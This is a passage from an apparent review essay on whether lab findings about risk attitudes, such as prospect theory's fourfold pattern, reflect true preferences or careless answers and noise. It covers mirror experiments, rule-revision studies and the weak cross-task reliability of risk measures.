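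That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a person who gets each question right 84% of the time will make at least one error in eight questions about 75% of the time. But many participants did much worse. Roughly a quarter gave six or more wrong answers, while someone guessing at random, without repeating a wrong answer, would give eight on average.

The quarter who made no errors behaved differently from the rest, with median valuations at or close to expected value for the mirrors but in line with prospect theory for the gambles.

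Banki and colleagues also counted incoherent answers, such as valuing ten boxes of $25 more highly than 90 boxes of $25. About 3% of participants gave such answers in earlier experiments, compared with 21% in Oprea's. Even among Oprea's participants who made no practice errors, the rate was 12.4%, higher than in any of the earlier studies. Banki and colleagues concluded that some participants had mistaken mirrors for gambles and that many had answered carelessly.

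### How random answers imitate prospect theory

As with the expensive balls, careless answers do not cancel out here, because a price list also limits how low or high an answer can go. Suppose a list runs from $0 to $25 and a participant picks the switching row at random. Their answers will average $12.50 whatever the boxes contain. That is $10 too much if ten of the 100 boxes contain $25, and $10 too little if 90 do. Simonsohn calls this effect regression to the mean. Here it pulls answers towards the middle of the list.

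The table shows the average valuations if 40% of people answer at random and everyone else values the mirror correctly. Dividing each average by $25 gives the probability weight that an experimenter would infer. The last column gives the weight from the 1992 prospect-theory formula.

| Boxes containing $25 | True value of the mirror | Average valuation | Apparent weight | 1992 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
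| 10 | $2.50 | $6.50 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 25 | $6.25 | $8.75 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 75 | $18.75 | $16.25 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 90 | $22.50 | $18.50 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The averages in this example look as if everybody weights probabilities, although nobody does. A pair of random answers is incoherent nearly half the time, so if 40% of participants answered at random, about 19% of all participants would give incoherent answers, close to the 21% that Banki and colleagues found.

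Random answers can also produce Oprea's correlation. Suppose careful people value every mirror correctly and value gambles exactly as the 1992 formulas predict. On the four gambles corresponding to the table, they would stray from expected value by about $3 on average in the direction of the pattern. People answering at random would stray by about $8 on both gambles and mirrors. People who made larger errors on mirrors would then also stray further from expected value on gambles, even though every careful person had a real attitude to risk.

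A second comment also attributes Oprea's results to the method he used to elicit valuations. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects valuing mirrors put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on ten boxes of $25, and that those who got the order right were much closer to expected value. That is far above 21%, and even random answers would produce this error only about 48% of the time. If the 55% figure is typical, some people must have misunderstood the method rather than merely ignored it.

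### Means, medians and careless answers

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) agreed that the design fails if people take mirrors for gambles, but denied that many did. He pointed out that the practice questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants earned nothing for getting them right first time. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% of participants answered all three questions that could reveal the confusion as if the mirror were a gamble. People who made more practice errors showed the pattern more strongly with gambles as well as with mirrors, which fits a general lack of effort better than confusion about mirrors alone.

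Oprea also found that his main results held among people who made no practice errors. Their average valuations of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction of the pattern in every task he examined (p < 0.001). About three-quarters of their errors were in that direction, and the correlation between valuations of mirrors and gambles was about as strong as before.

These results are real, but random answers would produce them too. On the four mirrors in the table, about 83% of random errors would fit the pattern, because more of the possible answers lie on that side of the correct one. Random answers also affect means and medians differently, so both sides can be right about the same data. If a quarter of people answered at random, which would produce roughly the 12.4% incoherence in the error-free group, the mean valuation of the ten-box mirror would rise by $2.50. The median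 would stay at the true value unless more than half of people answered at random.

Oprea argued that the median was fragile because a small change in the data could overturn it. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that the medians for most individual mirrors did not change in any of 150 random resamplings of the participants. Only about 3% of the participants who answered every practice question correctly gave the ten-box mirror a value close to the average. The median is the better guide to what a typical attentive person does. Still, a sizeable minority of these error-free participants misvalued a sure payment.

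By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that careless answers drawn towards the middle are the kind of shortcut that mirrors are meant to detect. Simonsohn accepts that such answers can produce the patterns that prospect theory predicts and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to them, but thinks such answers were much rarer in those experiments.

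The incoherence figures partly support Simonsohn. If 3% of people are incoherent, perhaps 6% answer at random, which would raise the average value of a 10% chance of $25 by only 60 cents and leave the median unchanged. Random answers at that rate cannot explain why Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14. But people who don't answer at random may still shade their answers towards the middle of the list. If everyone moved a fifth of the way there from the correct value, they would value ten boxes of $25 at $4.50 and 90 boxes at $20.50. The median would then show the fourfold pattern, but nobody would be incoherent, so counting incoherent answers would not detect the shading.

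### One choice at a time

When people make a single choice, such as between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, there is no middle value for careless answers to drift towards. Careless answers instead push the share taking the gamble towards 50%, whatever the odds. Wu ran an experiment with such choices, using both gambles and mirrors. Simonsohn reports on Data Colada that people took more risk when gains were unlikely than when they were likely, but the odds made no difference to choices involving mirrors. Random answers cannot explain why risk-taking changed with the odds.

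The result supports only part of prospect theory. About half of the participants took the 10% gamble, which is not clear evidence of a taste for long shots because people choosing at random would do the same. Another experiment points the other way. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that simple choices involving mirrors were nearly identical to choices involving gambles, with few incoherent answers.

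Choices and valuations can also differ because of noise alone. Suppose someone mildly prefers the safer of two gambles and chooses it 80% of the time. If pricing the gambles is harder, they might price the safer one higher only 55% of the time, without any change in preference. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out how much noise can make the two measures differ. For a person with stable preferences, both probabilities must lie on the same side of 50%. If Freeman and colleagues' online workers were all alike, they would pass this test, since most chose the sure $3 both in a single question and in a list.

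O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their tests to 323 earlier experiments and another 424 in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. People looked more cautious when choosing than when giving valuations in about 70 to 80% of the experiments. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. A more powerful test, which used each person's answers and assumed a particular form of noise, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, but choices were more cautious in about half of the groups and valuations in the other half. A gap between Oprea's price lists and Wu's single choices is therefore not enough to establish which method reveals people's real attitudes to risk.

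### Can a mistake also be a preference?

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), the economist Peter Wakker accepts that mirrors can produce the fourfold pattern but disputes that this counts against prospect theory. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational, and that in 1979 they wrote that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to, so it should also apply when there is no risk.

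Much of the dispute comes from the word "preference". Economists normally use it for whatever people choose, wisely or not. Oprea explains in a footnote that he uses it only for choices that reflect a person's true interests. A pattern that comes from mistakes is therefore a preference in the usual sense but not in Oprea's, and showing that the same mistakes occur without risk does not refute a preference in the usual sense. Wakker compares treating it as a refutation to saying that humans are not human because they share most of their genes with other apes.

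Wakker's point is a sound defence of prospect theory as a description of behaviour. Oprea also says he supports one of its two traditional readings, in which it describes mental shortcuts. Whether the behaviour reflects preferences or mistakes matters for advice and policy. The median student in the 1992 experiment would have paid $3 more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing $100. An adviser has no reason to object if the extra $3 reflects a genuine dislike of risk, but if it comes from misjudging the value, the student might welcome a correction. Wakker and two colleagues proposed such corrections in 2001, so treating the pattern as a mistake is not new.

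### Noisy numbers

Besides clicking at random, people may take in numbers imprecisely, even when they read them carefully, and adjust for the imprecision. If you see a prize only briefly and think it was about $20, but most prizes you have seen were smaller, it is sensible to guess a little below $20. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford showed in 2021 that this adjustment can make people turn down favourable small bets even if they care only about getting the highest average payoff.

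In their model the mind stores the logarithm of each sum with some random error, then combines it with expectations about typical sums. On average, a person is indifferent between a sure c and a chance p of winning x when:

x / c = (1 / p)^(1/β)

Here β is 1 if perception is exact and falls towards 0 as it gets noisier. With β = 0.8, the prize in an even gamble must be 2^1.25 ≈ 2.38 times the sure sum for the person to value the gamble and the sure sum equally, so they value the $20 coin-flip ticket at about $8.41 instead of $10. They perceive the difference between a large and a small sum as smaller than it is, which makes the large prize look less attractive, but they are not averse to risk in the usual sense. The model also avoids Rabin's paradox, because wealth plays no part in it.

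This simple version leaves other findings unexplained. The formula predicts the same choices when all the sums are multiplied by 20, whereas Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious at higher stakes. It also gives a 10% chance of $25 a value of about $1.41, below its expected value of $2.50, so it cannot explain why people favour long shots. Explaining that requires people to perceive probabilities noisily too, so that they treat 10% as somewhat higher.

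Joffily and van de Laar (2026) extend this idea in *A hierarchical Bayesian framework for the classical patterns of risk preferences*, combining prior beliefs about probabilities with a tendency to believe what one would like to be true. Their model produces the fourfold pattern in valuations, a simpler twofold pattern in choices, and loss aversion, all without probability weighting. In their review, *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (2026) argue that such biases may be the best response to imprecise perception. If so, they are not quite mistakes, although they still cost people money. Noisy perception would affect both gambles and mirrors, so these models fit Oprea's results more easily than a theory based on attitudes to risk. However, they do not easily explain why the most attentive participants valued the mirrors correctly but not the gambles.

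### When noise passes for caution

Noise can also distort comparisons between people. In the Holt-Laury menu, a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices out of ten, while someone choosing at random makes five on average, so errors make a risk-neutral person look cautious. In a menu where a risk-neutral person should make seven safe choices, the same errors would make them look fond of risk.

In 2016, Ola Andersson and colleagues re-examined the finding that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk averse. They gave a large group of Danes two price lists, one in which errors looked like risk aversion and one in which they looked like risk seeking. People with lower cognitive scores appeared more cautious in the first list and less cautious in the second. They seem to have differed in how many errors they made rather than in their attitude to risk.

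Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring errors caused by inattention biases measured risk aversion by 50% for the median person on one common but fairly complex type of task. But errors cannot explain all the caution in Holt and Laury's experiment. Random errors move a risk-neutral person's average number of safe choices towards five but never past it, whereas participants averaged more than seven at the highest stakes.

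Experimenters would like to identify the errors directly by asking people how sure they are of their decisions. Oprea's participants who doubted their own choices showed the fourfold pattern more strongly. It is still unclear whether such doubts reliably indicate mistakes, which Bernheim and colleagues tested in 2026 with choices between gambles. The question needs careful wording, because a person may be certain that a gamble is the right choice but very uncertain of winning it. The *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, which discusses their work, gives a question that separates these two meanings of certainty.

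### When risk itself makes the problem harder

Mirrors isolate mistakes, but people may make more mistakes with a gamble than with its mirror. Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa showed this in 2019 with a bidding problem. A company is worth either $20 or $120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more than that to the buyer. The buyer makes one offer without knowing the company's worth, and the owner accepts any offer of at least what the company is worth to them. An offer of $20 succeeds only for the $20 company, where it earns $10, or $5 on average across both cases. An offer of $120 always succeeds, but it loses $90 on the $20 company and gains $60 on the $120 company, for an average loss of $15. Many people still bid too much.

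The version without risk has two companies, one of each kind, and the buyer makes the same offer to both owners. The arithmetic is the same, but the buyer knows both cases will happen. According to Oprea, the share of people who bid too much was 20 percentage points lower in the riskless version. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also found that probability matching, which Brookins and colleagues blamed for the bad guesses in their card game, was about 8 points more common when the payment was risky.

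People therefore find it harder to think through several possible outcomes when only one of them will occur. This complicates the most natural use of mirrors, which is to subtract a person's error on the mirror from their error on the gamble and treat the remainder as their attitude to risk. Banki and colleagues tried a subtraction of this kind, and Oprea notes that the remainder was small compared with the original pattern. Even that remainder may include mistakes that people make only when there is risk.

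## Dominated choices, comprehension checks and second thoughts

Mirrors separate mistakes from attitudes to risk in simple gambles, but they are harder to build for tasks in which people also decide how much evidence to gather. Experimenters can also tell misunderstandings from preferences by looking for choices that no preference could justify, quizzing participants on the rules, pointing out contradictions and offering help.

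### Choices that no taste can justify

Experimenters can find mistakes by looking for dominated choices, without estimating anyone's utility function. But this method assumes that people care only about the sums they might win and the chances of winning them. Someone who also cares about what they would have won by choosing differently may prefer a dominated gamble.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from a 1992 experiment by Graham Loomes and colleagues. A single random number determines which row of the table applies to both gambles.

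| Chance of this row | First gamble pays | Second gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, against 38% for the second, so it dominates the second and pays 36 cents more on average. But in the last row, people who chose the first gamble win nothing and see that they could have had €30. The worst regret with the second gamble is smaller, because it is winning €9 instead of €30. A person who minds one large regret more than several small ones can therefore prefer the second gamble.

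In the 1992 experiment, 42% of the 90 participants chose it. Herweg and colleagues note that such effects shrink greatly when experimenters describe the gambles in words instead of in a table. A preference that disappears when the layout changes is probably not firm.

### The wasted cards in the forecasting game

Regret does not obviously explain the wasted cards in the forecasting game. A student who turns six cards for each of two forecasts has a 70.7% chance of being right each time. Turning five cards for one forecast and seven for the other also uses 12 cards, but it raises one chance to 75.0% and leaves the other at 70.7%. The second plan is better for both cautious and bold students.

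A third of the students' turns were wasteful in this way, but Brookins and colleagues report "no evidence" that misunderstanding or confusion caused departures from the best strategy. They argue that the game was easy to explain and the decision was familiar, because students in a long timed exam also choose between answering more questions and spending longer on each. They also report that no participant mentioned confusion in the closing questionnaire.

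The questionnaire is weak support. Its open questions asked students what their strategies were, whether they changed and whether other players had influenced them, so a student who wrongly believed that a sixth card helps would simply have described turning six cards. Students may also carry over a habit from exams, where extra time on a question usually helps a little, and expect every extra card to help.

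The evidence that students understood the rules is stronger. They nearly always followed the majority when one colour had a large lead, which they would not have done if they had misunderstood the goal. But a participant can know exactly how the score works and still not see that a sixth card is useless. Brookins and colleagues say the best strategy is extremely difficult to learn by trial and error, and their comparison of pay schemes does not depend on students finding it.

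Students who knew the rules could also have guessed against the visible majority. A student who expects colours to even out might see three red cards and two green ones and bet on green. That expectation is mistaken, because each hidden card is equally likely to be either colour. The experiment cannot show whether these students misunderstood the rules, because the questionnaire did not ask how the scoring worked or how often a forecast from five or six cards would be right.

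### What a quiz can catch

Experimenters ask such questions in comprehension quizzes before the experiment starts. The quizzes identify people who have misread the instructions, but are less good at predicting who will choose consistently. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, taught 596 Cornell students to read diagrams of investment plans and required them to answer nearly all the quiz questions correctly before continuing. The students then answered the same investment questions in several formats. The first answers of the 237 students who took part in both sessions contained 22.4% of the possible contradictions between formats.

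Excluding everyone who makes an error in the quiz would also remove many people who understand the task. If attentive people answer each of eight questions correctly 95% of the time, about 34% of them will make at least one error. If the experimenter allows one error, only about 6% of them fail, while someone guessing among three answers to each question passes about once in 400 attempts.

Excluding people who fail a comprehension quiz also changes the make-up of the sample. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) found that participants with better comprehension scores also did better on a test of reasoning. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that students who did well on cognitive tests were less risk averse and less prone to error. Exclusion may therefore remove some people who are truly risk averse as well as some who are confused,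 and make people look closer to maximising expected value than they are. Letting people retake the quiz until they pass, as Oprea did, avoids this problem, but they can then pass by ruling out wrong answers. It is safer to keep everyone and report the results both with and without those who failed.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Even people who understand the task may make choices that they would reject on reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 110 participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates. They first asked participants whether they wanted certain rules to choose gambles for them. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A instead of C. Those who declined the rule would choose between A and C themselves. The gambles appeared as coloured circles, so participants had to judge the rule without knowing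 the prizes.

On average, about 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules. About 10% accepted the reverse of a rule, such as one that would give them C in the example. Participants then made 33 choices, taken largely from earlier experiments in which many people had broken the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

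Finally, participants saw each accepted rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the contradiction in place. Any answer could count for payment. The table shows their responses, except for a few mixed ones. The last column shows how often people changed their choices to fit a reversed rule they had accepted and then broken.

| Rule | Times broken | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left contradiction | Changed choices to fit the reversed rule |
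|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same gamble when the same pair appears again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Keep the gamble chosen from three when one of the others disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Ignore a part that both gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
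| Never choose a dominated gamble | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a revision in either direction as correcting a mistake. Most revisions favoured the rule, and under this interpretation about half of the violations were mistaken choices between gambles.

Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of people, yet those who had chosen a dominated gamble changed their choice only 29% of the time. In half of the cases they kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. They can hardly have had a settled preference for both. Some may not have followed the explanation, since in the online experiment people with lower comprehension scores left more contradictions in place. Others may have been tired. People left 31% of contradictions in place at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last,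 though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger (33% against 65%) in a version where people had to pay $1 to decline a rule and faced more revisions.

### Are they pleasing the experimenter?

Participants who see a rule next to a choice that breaks it may think the experimenter disapproves, and change the choice to please. The reversed rules help to measure this effect. Participants changed their choices to fit a proper rule 47% of the time and to fit a reversed one 20% of the time, so the wish to please cannot explain all the changes.

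The comparison is weaker for individual rules. Online, where independence was the only rule tested, people changed their choices in 31% of cases for both the rule and its reverse. People with below-average reasoning scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. If breaking independence were simply a mistake, we would expect better reasoners to side with the rule more often.

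Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. They found firm evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two rules, transitivity and keeping the chosen gamble when another option disappears. The result for the second rule held, with smaller effects, in a new online experiment with 451 people. They found no such evidence for dominance or independence, and suggest that people may struggle to recognise violations of more complicated rules. For some rules there are too few data to say much. For example, only seven cases involved the reverse of the rule that people should choose the same gamble again.

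Benjamin and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that a simple logical rule is attractive in itself, and that a reversed rule gives nobody a good reason to resist the original. The screen shows no motives a person might have for breaking the rule, such as avoiding regret.

Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment to deal with such problems. They removed the reversed rules, called the remaining four "choice assistants", and chose gambles in which regret might matter. Participants could revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. The researchers classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up obeying and accepting the rule, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and rejected it.

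About 60% of behaviour patterns were consistent with expected utility. Another 25% were violations that could be classified, roughly 70% of them as intentional and 30% as mistakes. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for every rule except dominance. The intentional share is high partly because Herweg and colleagues picked gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. Someone who never understood a rule could also reject it and keep breaking it, and those violations would count as intentional. Still, the result shows that an experimenter can make violations look like mistakes or like preferences by changing the gambles, the wording and the chance to revise.

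### Investing for retirement, twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked students to imagine choosing investments at 35 and 50 that would determine their yearly income after 65. The students saw essentially the same choices in seven formats, such as a tree of successive decisions or a list of final incomes and their odds. The researchers then showed them pairs of their answers side by side and, without stating a rule, asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could change either answer, both or neither.

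Participants made contradictory answers consistent 46.0% of the time. They changed answers that already agreed 1.9% of the time when the program asked about them. Most of the students in the second sample repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. By the end of that session, contradictions had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

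One kind of contradiction did not decline, with a rate of about 14% at both the start and the end. Some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had previously turned down a safe plan at 35. This might be a real preference, in which the rejected safe income serves as a reference point, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

The questions about consistent answers show that students did not change their minds just because someone asked. Students may still have responded to hints, because the wording was different when their answers conflicted. They then read that they had chosen one option, "but in another question" the other. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that "but" suggests an error, and that using the same letters for an option in different formats may have hinted at the expected answer.

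Students who revised their choices explained in about 46% of responses that the first choice had been a mistake, and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for consistency, but the second could also mean that the experiment created the preference it recorded.

The repeat session provides a better check. Students' answers in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time before revision and 72.2% afterwards. The improvement is small, but it is hard to explain if students revised their answers only to please the experimenter, since they could then have reached a different consistent set each time.

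Reconsidering hardly moved the students towards expected value. The riskier option always had the higher average, for example an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000 a year (an average of $166,500) against a sure $150,000. In the main choices at age 50, the share taking the riskier option rose by only about 0.4 percentage points at each stage of revision. In Benjamin and colleagues' model with random error, the variance of the error fell by about 70% over the two sessions, but average risk aversion did not change. It was between that of logarithmic and square-root utility, so most students preferred the riskier option from the start. Students who are less comfortable with risk, or who are choosing with real money, might revise differently.

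### Advice, training and displayed averages

Participants may need new information as well as another look to correct a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues trained a random half of their students in probability before the choices. These students made an average of 5.6 contradictions, against 6.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choices used only probabilities of 25% and 50%, so there was little for the training to correct.

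The screen showed Tversky and Kahneman's students the expected values, so they did not have to calculate them, but they still showed the fourfold pattern. Since every student saw the expected values, the experiment cannot measure how much the display helped.

Arguments have had mixed effects on whether people follow the rules of decision theory. In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the rules with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices were consistent with the rules either before or after the discussion. Benjamin and colleagues point out that an experimenter in such a conversation may steer people without meaning to. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments in two experiments. In the first, 29 people made imaginary choices, read an argument against what they had chosen and then chose again. Breaking the independence axiom was still the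 most common pattern. Herweg and colleagues report that recent experiments with real payments have confirmed that people often keep choices that break the axiom. In the second experiment, people read arguments for and against the axiom before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, even though most of them obeyed the axiom in one of the two problems.

Thinking longer without advice also makes choices somewhat more consistent. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman gave people 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of their answers. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency with expected utility, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761. This does not imply that choices moved towards expected value, because a very cautious person can also be perfectly consistent.

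People's willingness to take advice also depends on how the experimenter presents it. Accepting a rule that chooses on one's behalf is like taking advice, and about 85% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted each rule. When Herweg and colleagues offered their choice assistants without including absurd alternatives, acceptance ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the rule.

### What would count as a stable preference

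A stable preference should persist after people are clearly told what it costs. It should also appear in different formats, and again some weeks later, when people have probably forgotten their earlier answers. An experiment testing for such a preference should leave people as free to keep a choice as to change it, and should check whether they would also change it to follow bad advice. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions, though Benjamin and colleagues come close for imaginary investments.

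The forecasting game would be a good place to apply them, because the arithmetic is easy to show. An experimenter could show students the average score for each number of cards and how widely scores vary. Students who then switched to five or fifteen cards would have been misjudging the trade-off. Those who kept turning seven, in a different layout and again a month later, would probably want something besides money, such as feeling fairly sure of each forecast. The test for students who turned six cards would be even simpler. The experimenter could tell them that the sixth card is wasted and see whether they still turned it.

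## Whether laboratory behaviour carries over to decisions outside

Ecological validity is the extent to which a laboratory task resembles, and predicts, the decisions it stands for. A task can look like a real decision without predicting it. If what it measures changes from one task or month to the next, it is unlikely to predict much outside the laboratory. A student who learned what turning seven cards cost, and still turned seven a month later, would have a stable preference in a card game. That would not show that the student spends too long researching a purchase or checking an essay.

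### The analyst and the card game

Brookins and colleagues presented their card game as an analyst's forecasts of share prices. They chose the laboratory because data on how much evidence real employees gather are mostly unavailable, and because employees who gather more may differ from their colleagues in other ways. They name students in a timed exam, journalists and detectives as people who face the same trade-off.

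The story shares important features with real work. Gathering evidence for one forecast leaves less time for others, pay depends on both volume and accuracy, and luck hides the effect of a good strategy. Brookins and colleagues set the minimum at five cards to keep sessions short. How much evidence people gathered had only a weak effect on expected pay, which they considered useful for studying feedback. But this makes the game a poorer guide to what people do when gathering too much evidence is expensive.

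The decision in the card game is familiar from exams, but the best strategy is not necessarily the same. An exam has a fixed number of questions, so a student who has answered them all should spend the remaining time checking. In the card game, players can keep making forecasts until the cards run out. Many exams also deduct nothing for a wrong answer. If the card game had no deduction for wrong forecasts, turning five cards at a time would earn 14.1 points on average and turning all fifteen would earn 6.7. This gap is much larger than under the actual rules, where the averages are 8.3 and 6.7. Nobody has compared the same students' exam habits with the number of cards they turn.

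The analyst story leaves out a more important risk, which is that real forecasts often fail together. An analyst who is too hopeful about one bank is probably too hopeful about others. In the experiment, cards in different forecasts are independent, so good and bad luck partly cancel, and a block of five-card forecasts has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If the results of any two forecasts had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 8.9. Under the earlier approximation, which subtracts λ times the variance from the average score, a cautious player should then switch from five cards to fifteen once λ exceeds about 0.02, instead of 0.10. A real analyst may therefore have a better reason than the students had to research each forecast thoroughly.

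### What simple tasks leave out

In most of the tasks described so far, participants are told the odds, play for small sums and make choices that affect only themselves. The table shows which way each feature missing from these tasks should push behaviour, judging from the earlier experiments and simple calculations.

| Feature missing from most tasks | Likely effect on risk-taking | Likely effect on evidence gathering |
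|---|---|---|
| Unknown odds | People who learn from a few cases neglect rare outcomes | Evidence is worth more, but its reliability is harder to judge |
| Large stakes | More caution | More evidence is worth buying, and people probably buy too little |
| Repeated contact with clients or colleagues | More caution if others remember errors | More evidence than the money alone justifies |
| Deciding for somebody else | Depends on who bears the losses | Too little if the decider pays for the evidence, too much if the other person does |

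Higher stakes can make much more evidence worth buying. With the 60/40 urns and balls at 50 cents, a risk-neutral person playing for $20 should stop at a lead of two, after about four balls on average. Playing for $400, they should hold out for a lead of ten, which takes about 48 balls. When the price was a fifth as high, the students in that experiment bought only 9.4 balls instead of 6.6. If people respond as weakly to larger prizes, they will usually gather too little evidence for important decisions, although the card game results seem to suggest they would gather too much.

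People who gather evidence for decisions that affect others may gather too little or too much. A detective who closes a case early saves time, but an innocent suspect suffers if the detective is wrong. Brookins and colleagues cite legal research that names careless gathering and handling of evidence as a major cause of wrongful convictions in the United States. A doctor may instead order an extra scan, because the patient or insurer pays for it and the doctor may be blamed for a missed diagnosis. A task in which the same person pays for the evidence and is affected by the result cannot reproduce either problem.

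### Do different tasks measure the same caution?

If risk aversion is a lasting trait, people who are cautious in one task should be cautious in others. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, measured the risk attitudes of 1,507 adults with six paid tasks. These included the Holt-Laury menu, a longer set of price lists, and games in which turning another card or pumping a balloon again adds money but may end the round with a loss.

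The same people's measured attitudes to risk differed greatly between tasks. The Holt-Laury menu classified 24% of them as risk seeking, one of the card games 79% and the balloon game none. Only 13% of people received the same label in all six tasks, compared with the 9% expected if everyone's results were shuffled at random. People's positions relative to one another were not much more consistent. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with the highest between the two tasks that used price lists.

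Pedroni and colleagues also estimated the parameters of prospect theory separately for three tasks, and the results were still inconsistent. The typical person gave a loss 1.64 times the weight of an equal gain in the price lists, 1.36 times in another set of gambles and only 0.43 times in the card game. The same person may therefore appear loss averse in one task but give losses less weight than gains in another.

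Self-reports of risk-taking agree with one another better than behavioural tasks do. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) studied the same 1,507 people with 39 measures. Some were behavioural tasks, and others asked people how willing they were to take risks, or how often they did risky things such as smoking and gambling. The average correlation was 0.08 between behavioural tasks, 0.20 between questions about willingness, and 0.06 between the two kinds of measure.

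After six months, 109 participants repeated all the measures. The correlation between their first and second results averaged 0.46 for the behavioural tasks and 0.68 for the questions about willingness to take risks. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score summarising what the measures had in common. It was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, but it explained little or none of the variation in how people behaved in the tasks.

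The largest review, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents who answered the same questions or did the same tasks at least twice. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was 0.25 for behavioural tasks and about 0.6 for both kinds of self-report. Among the tasks, it was highest for investment choices (0.33) and lowest for insurance choices (0.21). The average correlation between pairs of measures was 0.17.

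Noise could produce some of this disagreement. If two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 measured exactly the same trait, their results would correlate at only 0.25, close to the average of 0.20 that Bagaïni and colleagues found between behavioural measures. But they also found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Correcting for this noise in Frey and colleagues' data, by dividing the correlation of 0.08 by the average reliability of 0.46, raises it to only about 0.17. The tasks therefore probably also measure partly different things. Self-reports may agree better in part because people remember the same episodes, and want to give the same impression, each time they answer.

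### Do the measures predict conduct?

Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, used a representative panel of the Dutch population to test whether several measures of risk attitude predict behaviour. The measures were related to risky financial decisions in the experiment, but not to the risks people took with money, health and employment in their own lives. The most complex measures did worse than simpler ones, which suggests that a more sophisticated task would not solve the problem. Charness and colleagues conclude that the measures are valid in settings close to the original task but lose validity in more distant ones.

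Frey and colleagues also found only a weak link between behavioural tasks and how often people took real risks, with an average correlation of 0.03, which explains about 0.1% of the differences between people in risk-taking. Questions about willingness to take risks did better, at 0.13, but the same people reported both their attitudes and their conduct, which may have raised the correlation. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* distinguishes people's self-reported attraction to risks, in general and in six areas such as health and finance, from how often they take them, and finds that general attraction is also a poor predictor of frequency.

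Attitudes to risk may influence decisions outside the laboratory even if the measured link is weak. Somebody without savings cannot buy shares, however willing they are to take risks, and a cautious person may ride a motorcycle because there is no bus. A measure with a reliability of 0.25 also cannot correlate with anything at more than 0.5, the square root of its reliability. Still, an adviser would have little evidence to support choosing a client's investments from one price list.

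### Insurance and television prizes

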